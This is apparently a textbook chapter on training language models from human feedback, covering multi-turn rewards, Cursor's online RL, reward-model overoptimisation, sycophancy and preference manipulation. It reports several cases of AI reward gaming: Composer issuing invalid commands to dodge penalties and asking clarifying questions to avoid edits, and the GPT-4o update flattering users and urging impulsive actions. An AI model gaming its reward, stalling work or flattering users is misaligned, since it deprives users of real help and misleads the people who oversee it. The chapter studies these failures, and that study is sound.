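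*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's earlier replies affect its last one. The researchers took finished conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. Over 2,973 conversations, this raised scores by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing every reply can also remove context the model needs. For example, a user's "yes" to a question from the model means nothing without the question.

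The researchers then took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations, at least one improved the result. Some of these improvements could be due to chance, since the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation, but a check on one model found larger gains than rerunning the conversation produced. A single bad reply can therefore make the result worse, though most replies do little harm.

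The easiest remedy for users is to ask the model to summarize all their requirements, then paste the summary into a new conversation. Developers can also train models to overcome this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses a form of self-distillation in which the same model acts as teacher and student, with the teacher seeing the whole request at once and the student seeing it in pieces. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. The training required neither human feedback nor a stronger model.

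### Rewarding a question for what it leads to

A model could avoid many wrong guesses by first asking the user a clarifying question, but training on single replies does little to encourage this. When annotators compare a clarifying question with a complete answer, without seeing the rest of the conversation, the answer usually looks more helpful.

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of guessing what the user wants, and a right answer scores 1 and anything else 0. If only the first reply counts, guessing scores 0.4 on average and asking a question scores 0. Now suppose that later replies count too, that a question leads to a right answer 90% of the time, that the model recovers from half of its wrong guesses after the user corrects it, and that each extra exchange subtracts 0.1. Asking then averages $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and guessing averages $0.4 + 0.6 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.64$. If the request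 is clearer and the guess has an 80% chance of being right, guessing averages 0.88, so the model should just answer.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, built this kind of reward into training. The reward for a reply $m$ is the expected score of the whole conversation that follows from it:

$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{later turns}}\big[R(\text{conversation so far},\, m,\, \text{later turns})\big]$$

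The score $R$ is a measure of whether the conversation achieved the user's goal, plus a language model's rating of how engaging it was, minus a penalty for length. To estimate the expected score, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini play a user whose goal is hidden from the trained model and continue the conversation several times. Looking two turns ahead balanced benefit and computation well. The researchers used these estimates as rewards to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, with no human annotation.

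In one example, the user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. The original model's code also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The trained model responded with questions about which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors. The code scored higher for immediate helpfulness, but the questions received a higher multi-turn reward.

Training improved results on three simulated tasks by an average of 18.5% over the original model when that model was given a prompt that encouraged questions. The absolute gains were small. The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 11% to 13%, and accuracy on difficult mathematics problems rose from 12.5% to 16.5%.

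The researchers also asked 201 paid participants to write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% compared with the original model and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. About 57% of its users rated their document as very good, compared with 39% for the original model. Participants had to exchange at least eight messages on a topic from a fixed list, so the study can't show whether people with their own work to finish would welcome the questions as much. One participant complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

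Training also made the model ask for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for it on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, down from 90%.

### Training on what users do

A simulated user may behave differently from a real one. Companies whose product is already in use can record real reactions, such as whether people accept a suggestion, edit it, rate it or complain in their next message. They convert these reactions into rewards, update the model, test it and release the new version. Its users then supply the next round of data.

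Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has described such a loop for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The user presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the basic reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

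$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. No annotator could label these cases in advance, because even a perfect programmer often can't tell what someone else will type next. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on later suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method estimates how a small change to the model would affect its average reward, and this works only with suggestions from the current model. So after each update, Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions, which took between one and a half and two hours in 2025. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) but saw fewer unwanted ones.

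Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that writes and edits code on request. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that each round uses billions of tokens of user interactions. Before a release, they test that the new version hasn't got worse, since an update can cause forgetting. The whole process takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The improvements are modest, and the company gives no margins of error.

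Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid commands, so the model began to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The number of edits dropped sharply until Cursor changed the reward. A reward based on edits doesn't distinguish questions that uncover what the user wants from questions that only postpone the work.

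### Weak and missing signals

Pressing Tab to accept a code suggestion is a fairly clear signal, but not pressing it is less clear. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of Cursor's loop that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends longer than that reading a good suggestion would be recorded the same way as one who dislikes it.

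Conversations contain even less explicit feedback. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from real chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative, and the remaining 1% or so were positive. Most of the neutral messages were new requests. A user who is happy with a recipe probably leaves without saying so, which means a system that learns only from explicit comments learns mainly about its failures.

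Some complaints were also unjustified, such as when users complained that the model wouldn't answer sensitive questions it was right to refuse. Training on these complaints would teach the model to answer such questions, just as training on approval can teach it to flatter users.

Even so, such data can be useful. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), researchers at Meta trained models on users' comments and earlier conversations. The models did better than strong baselines at serving individual users, and the comments also improved the models' performance on reasoning tasks. The experiments used a fixed collection of past conversations. The researchers expect a continually updated model to gain much more, but they didn't test one.

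### Estimating which users pay attention

Some chatbots occasionally show two answers and ask the user to pick one. The user knows what they wanted better than a hired annotator does, but may click on either answer just to continue. A company can't easily check for careless clicks by asking everyone the same test question, because users choose their own prompts.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of different strength. Let $\mu$ be the share of cases in which careful people prefer the stronger model's answer, and let $\eta$ be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. The chance that the user picks the stronger model's answer is

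$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user should pick the stronger model about 37 times out of 50, a half-attentive one 31 times and a random one 25 times. A random user will almost never reach 37 but has about a 6% chance of reaching 31, so 50 choices distinguish random users from fully attentive ones much better than from half-attentive ones. Cai and Li's algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. It doesn't need the prompts or answers.

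In experiments, researchers kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on those users' choices with DPO. With $\mu = 0.74$, the trained model beat the original 64% of the time, compared with 60% when they kept everyone. When both answers came from the same model, $\mu$ was 0.5 and filtering did not help, because careful users and users who choose at random then produce the same pattern.

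The users in these experiments were simulated and followed the formula exactly, with a reward model standing in for careful judgement. Real users may be attentive and still disagree with the majority. Someone who likes a weaker model's short answers would often choose them, and the method would wrongly count this preference as carelessness. Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, although they suggest grouping users when it isn't.

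### Praise that depends on the learner

Even attentive people don't always react to the same behaviour in the same way. A parent may applaud a toddler, but not a ten-year-old, for getting half the soup into their mouth. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people also judge a learning program this way. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, and rated each of its steps from −50 to 50. In the first two rounds, one group's dog walked straight through the forbidden squares, another's took a safe detour and a third's took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

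Three groups of participants gave feedback on the same first step of the detour. The average feedback was +9.8 from those who had seen the bad behaviour, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour twice, and −10.8 from those who had seen the best route.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

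$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

$Q(s, a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value of what the learner normally does there. Suppose crossing the forbidden squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +5 for a dog that usually crosses the squares and −5 for one that usually takes the best route. The formula doesn't fit participants' feedback perfectly, because it gives 0 for a dog that already takes the detour, but participants punished that dog. They seem to have judged the detour partly against the behaviour they wanted.

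Ratings that depend on the learner's current behaviour cause problems for developers who store feedback and train on it later. If the record contains only the situation, the action and the rating, the model can't take that behaviour into account. A model trained on ratings of +5 and −5 for the same step would learn that the step is worth 0. If all the ratings came from early in training, the model would learn that a detour is good and might never move on to the best route. People also tend to give less praise once a learner has mastered something, so recent records may make a good action look unimportant.

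A robot experiment shows how a model can unlearn good behaviour in this way. It used TAMER, an earlier method that treats each piece of feedback as an example of the reward an action deserves, and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The researchers used many quick rewards to train a robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. Because this was less than the earlier total, TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still below its estimate for moving forward, and the robot moved forward.

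MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, uses feedback as a direction for the next update, so any praise makes the action more likely. One of the researchers used it to teach a robot five behaviours in under two minutes each. The feedback has to reach the model while it still behaves as it did when the person reacted. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can learn poor behaviour under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage, and proves that a modified version converges for all three.

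Chatbot users aren't usually trying to train anything, so their reactions may depend less on the model's progress than the dog trainers' reactions did. But their expectations can still rise as models improve. A developer who stores ratings can record which model version each one was for and give less weight to ratings of old versions. Comparisons may stay useful longer than ratings, as they did in the Chatbot Arena votes, because the person judges two outputs against each other.

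## Limits that human feedback shares with labelled data

When a company stores its users' ratings and comparisons for later training, they become a fixed dataset, like the labels in ordinary supervised learning. A stored preference can depend on information that nobody recorded, and it can go out of date. It also has weaknesses that most labels don't, because the person who gave it was reacting to a model that may have learned to please people.

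### How a reward model combines conflicting preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses a hypothetical chatbot to show what happens when users' incomes affect their choices but aren't in the data. The chatbot helps school pupils apply to college, and the company running it asks users which answers they find more helpful. An answer could cover the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families, but most of the users are well off and would rather read about something else.

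Suppose that, in illustrative units, 80% of users gain 1 from other content and the remaining 20% gain 10 from information about the grant. The average benefit is $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ for the grant information and $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$ for the other content, so the chatbot would do more good by mentioning the grant. But the comparisons record only that users prefer the other content by 80 to 20. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula therefore scores the grant information lower, by $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the difference. If the chatbot initially mentions the grant in half its answers, ideal training with a penalty of $\beta = 0.2$ would cut that share to about 0.1%.

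Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general rule for any number of outputs. If people compare every pair equally often and the data are unlimited, the reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. With $n$ outputs, it is the average share of people who prefer an output to each of the others:

$$\text{Borda count}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

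Suppose 60% of users like an answer about college rankings best, then one about costs, then one about campus life. The other 40% like the answer about costs best, then the one about campus life, then the one about rankings.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to each alternative | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 60% (costs), 60% (campus life) | 60% |
| Costs | 40% (rankings), 100% (campus life) | 70% |
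| Campus life | 40% (rankings), 0% (costs) | 20% |

The answer about costs comes first, although most users prefer the one about rankings, which would have won if the data had contained only those two answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that users can also gain by lying. If the 60% who prefer rankings falsely put costs last, the Borda count for costs drops to 40%, the count for campus life rises to 50%, and the answer about rankings wins.

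The Borda count gives the same ranking as average benefit when hidden context affects every output in the same random way, as occasional lapses of judgment might. The rankings can differ when one output matters a great deal to a few people. No algorithm can fix this using comparisons alone. If the low-income students had gained only 1 unit from the grant information, they would have made the same choices, but the other content would have been better on average. The company could ask people how much each answer helped them, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

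### Scores that show disagreement

The remedy they propose, distributional preference learning, gives each output a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each output, and predicts people's choices with

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. A wide range is a sign that something missing from the input affects how people judge the output.

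The researchers tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic. In half of the comparisons people had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The combined data didn't show which criterion people had used. The researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

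| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, pessimistic score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

An output has only a 1% chance of scoring below its pessimistic score. Using this score penalises responses that look excellent by one standard and terrible by the other. Without the pessimistic score, the new method did worse than the standard one.

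The method also detected that information was missing. In the version with a mean and standard deviation, the outputs themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. To find out what is missing, somebody still has to look at the cases with the widest ranges. If a company already knows that its annotators answered two different questions, it is simpler to record which one they answered.

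### Reward models for individual users

Another response is to stop pooling preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a model trained on everyone's preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, the model suits the 40% badly. Gârbacea concedes that personal models could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their current values or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes safety limits that apply to everyone.

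Personalised reward models may not learn what the user likes. The usual method puts a user's earlier comparisons into the reward model's input. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such models by swapping the labels "chosen" and "rejected" in those comparisons, so that they described a user with the opposite tastes. About 86% of the predictions that had been right before the swap stayed the same.

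The models did use the earlier comparisons. On one dataset, including them raised a small Qwen model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%, when guessing gives 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions a user had asked before. Similarly, the classifiers in an earlier section may not learn to apply rules they receive in their input.

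Wang and colleagues' own method uses each earlier comparison to make a small, temporary change to some of the reward model's weights. This raises the scores of responses that resemble the chosen one and lowers the scores of those that resemble the rejected one, so swapping the labels reverses the effect. About 78% of initially correct predictions changed after a swap. The Qwen model's accuracy on new comparisons was 75%, 64% and 61% on three datasets. On two of these, seven of the eight existing methods scored between 48% and 54%. All the users were simulated and the models had at most about a billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about real people, whose tastes are probably less regular.

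Some questions have more than one acceptable answer, so there is no need to choose a single best one. Malaysia's independence, for example, can mean that of Malaya in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts. Each prompt had three answers, and three people judged whether each was acceptable. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three people. Chua and colleagues see this as evidence that choosing only one answer discards others that are valid.

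The figure can't show that the accepted answers reflect different cultural views, although participants' written reasons sometimes did. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had spread those acceptances at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority support. The figure does support asking whether each answer is acceptable, because a forced choice between two good answers records one of them as worse.

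### Reward models that go out of date

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of outputs from an early version of the model being trained. Training then changes that version until it produces outputs unlike any that people compared. The comparisons are still correct, like the demonstrations in behaviour cloning, but they no longer cover the outputs that the reward model has to score.

Measuring the effect with people would take a huge number of judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced them with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and tracked the gold model's score. The small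 model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

$$\text{gold score} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model (this $\beta$ isn't the strength of the penalty). With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when the language model writes about 150 outputs and keeps the one the small model scores highest. With about 22,000 outputs to choose from, it falls to 0.75. Searching harder finds outputs that the small model likes more and the gold model likes less.

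The fall in quality requires something other than simple random errors, such as a systematic mistake about unfamiliar outputs. If a reward model's errors were normally distributed and unrelated to quality, its highest-scoring outputs would have scored well partly because they were good and partly because of error. Quality would still improve, but more slowly than the scores.

Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and related methods, which don't use a separate reward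 model, still have the problem and follow the same curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining several reward models, so that a flaw in one has less influence.

A newer study measures how far extra comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified setting, the improvement over the starting model is at most

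$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much outputs vary in quality, $K$ is the permitted divergence from the starting model, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, so they can be used, at most, to identify the best of those outputs. The best of many random draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly with more draws. If every output is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%.

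Aouad and colleagues then used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Developers can also use the result to decide when to stop, since the divergence they permit should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But a simulated judge labelled all the comparisons, and they included only the starting model's outputs, so the study doesn't test what happens when people compare the outputs of an improved model.

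### Collecting fresh comparisons

Collecting new feedback repeatedly is the natural answer to a stale reward model, and the last step of RLHF already includes it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a language model with 410 million parameters gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and optimised the language model against it.

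In the first round, the gold score became negative when the language model moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at that distance. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but training on only the newest 1,000 also brought a large improvement over the first round. Fresh comparisons therefore helped even when the number used for training did not increase. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every method the researchers tried.

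Starting each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable choice. A model carried over from the previous round couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation, partly because its outputs had lost their variety.

Pooling worked well here because the gold model's preferences never changed, so old comparisons stayed correct. When people's standards rise or their rules change, old comparisons may do harm, and a developer faces the same choice as with concept drift. Collecting comparisons from people is also slow and expensive, as *RLHF Deciphered* notes.

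### Ratings that reward flattery

Even recent human feedback can reward the wrong behaviour. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as pursuing human approval by exploiting the quirks of the people who judge a model's responses, without improving the responses.

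The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that its changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings count half as much as the main reward, the frank answer scores 1.10 and the flattering one 1.05. If they count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, with 1.5 against 1.2.

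OpenAI's checks before the release didn't prevent the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that tests on stored prompts missed it and that some expert testers found the model slightly "off". But users who tried the new version liked it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. User approval had rewarded the behaviour in training, and it also served as the evidence for releasing the model.

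OpenAI's explanation of GPT‑4o's flattery covers one release and isn't a controlled experiment, so it can't show how much of the flattery came from user ratings and how much from other changes. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would revise its training and system prompts and strengthen its safeguards for honesty. It also acknowledged that a single default personality can't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A developer can keep ratings as one signal among several and let expert testers stop a release, but then has to decide when to overrule what users say they like.

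### Answers without a preference behind them

All these methods assume that a person who picks an answer prefers it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that this is often untrue when the question concerns values. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who were asked the same political questions again months later often gave answers that looked almost random. Many had answered without having an opinion.

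Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of response. Some people have no view and choose because the task requires it. Others form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, and may choose differently if a treatment's "90% survival rate" is reworded as a "10% mortality rate". Faults in the questionnaire also produce misleading answers, for instance when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting. The remaining responses reflect genuine preferences, which tend to be stable over time and across wordings.

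Annotators without a real view distort a reward model less if they choose at random than if they share a bias. Suppose 60% of annotators have a real view, and 70% of those prefer a short answer to a long one. If the other 40% choose at random, the short answer still wins with 62% of the votes, though by a smaller margin. If they always choose the long answer because it looks more thorough, it wins with 58%, and collecting more votes only reinforces the wrong ranking in the reward model.

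In two datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers were skewed in particular directions. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13 points out of 100. The labels therefore depend heavily on which annotators a developer includes. The filtered labels aren't necessarily better, because people who answer inconsistently may also hold different views, and removing them could exclude minority views.

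Ghafouri and colleagues suggest testing the feedback before training on it, by repeating some questions later, rewording them and varying the order of the answers. Repetition wouldn't catch an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "comforting", because that person's answers would be consistent. They don't want developers to abandon RLHF, and they accept that people's choices are probably sound when one response is clearly better. Their doubts apply mainly to subjects such as political neutrality, emotional support and harm.

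### Models that change what people want

A model may partly cause even a person's genuine preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose recommendation system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want them, so he values the first one at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. Over three or more steps, showing him conspiracy theories has a higher total value than leaving him alone.

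To describe such cases, Carroll and colleagues let the reward depend on the person's state of mind. The system in the example maximises

$$\sum_{t} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$$

where $a_t$ is what the system does in situation $s_t$ at step $t$, and $\theta_t$ is Bob's state of mind at that moment. The usual theory of reinforcement learning has only one reward function, $R$, so it can't express the question of which Bob should judge the outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers.

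| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores everything they wanted earlier |
| The person at the start | Can stop them from changing their mind |
| The person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them to do better than that |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May permit almost nothing |
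| The person now, ignoring all later steps | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One version of the person chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | May permit nothing at all |

Judging a system by a person's initial preferences has risks, though it looks like the safest choice and resembles training on a fixed set of comparisons. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the company collected his preferences, the system would try to keep him believing them. Collecting his preferences again might not help, because he would ask for more of the same. This choice can also lead a system to push people into changing their lives. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would push him into it and keep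 him there.

They place the usual RLHF for chatbots closest to judging by the views a person holds at the end, because annotators compare responses after reading them. A response that wins people over by flattery, an air of authority or leaving things out then counts as good. Reading two summaries is unlikely to change an annotator much, but the concern is greater when a company repeatedly trains on the reactions of people who use its chatbot every day.

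The paper uses small mathematical models as examples and doesn't measure whether any chatbot has changed its users in this way. The mathematics also can't show which influence is bad, since Bob's numbers would equally fit a pupil who hates mathematics until a good teacher makes it enjoyable. Labels collected before a model exists can't reward it for changing people, but they have the weakness described in the third row, because they preserve what people thought at the time.

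### Automatic checks, AI judges and rubrics

For mathematics and code, developers can often avoid some of these problems by using a program instead of people to check whether an answer is right. Flattery doesn't affect the program's verdict, and it judges unfamiliar solutions as accurately as familiar ones, so it doesn't become outdated as a reward model does. But it checks only what somebody thought to include, and a model can learn to exploit the gaps, as Cursor's Composer did when it issued invalid commands to avoid a penalty.

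Checks work badly when the right answer depends on social expectations. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, studied agents that write messages using people's emails, calendars and stored memories. Some earlier methods gave an agent a list of words or facts to leave out, then searched its message for them without considering the context. If the list contained "chemotherapy", a message telling a colleague "she has her cancer treatment on Monday" would pass, while one appropriately telling a nurse about the chemotherapy appointment would fail.

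An AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs, can read the whole situation along with a set of written principles. When standards change, the developer edits the principles instead of relabelling old verdicts. Someone still has to decide whose principles to write down, and the judge may combine them badly, as gpt-oss-safeguard did when rules interacted. Tamber and colleagues object that a judge without human guidance also has hidden biases. If the developer never updates the judge, it is a fixed reward model, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit its errors.

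A rubric divides the judgment into separate criteria for a particular task. Scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately removes the confusion in the Anthropic dataset. A rubric for college advice could also require information about financial aid, even if few users vote for it. But this works only if the rubric's author thinks of low-income students and gives the criterion enough weight. Criteria drift also affects rubrics, because people may discover what they want only after seeing some outputs.

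Tamber and colleagues kept people involved by giving the AI judge human opinions. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of agents' messages. Annotators marked private information that a message leaked and relevant information that it left out, then explained which message they preferred. The judge receives these comments when it scores a new message for the same task. Its verdicts were more reliable with the comments, and small models trained on its scores followed people's privacy norms more closely.

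This reuses each explanation many times, but the explanations are still a fixed dataset. Two annotators agreed on the better message 78% of the time, so the judge also inherits their disagreements. People saw a pair only if three AI models all agreed that at least one of the messages leaked something. If one model missed a leak, the people whose judgment was supposed to correct the models might never see it.
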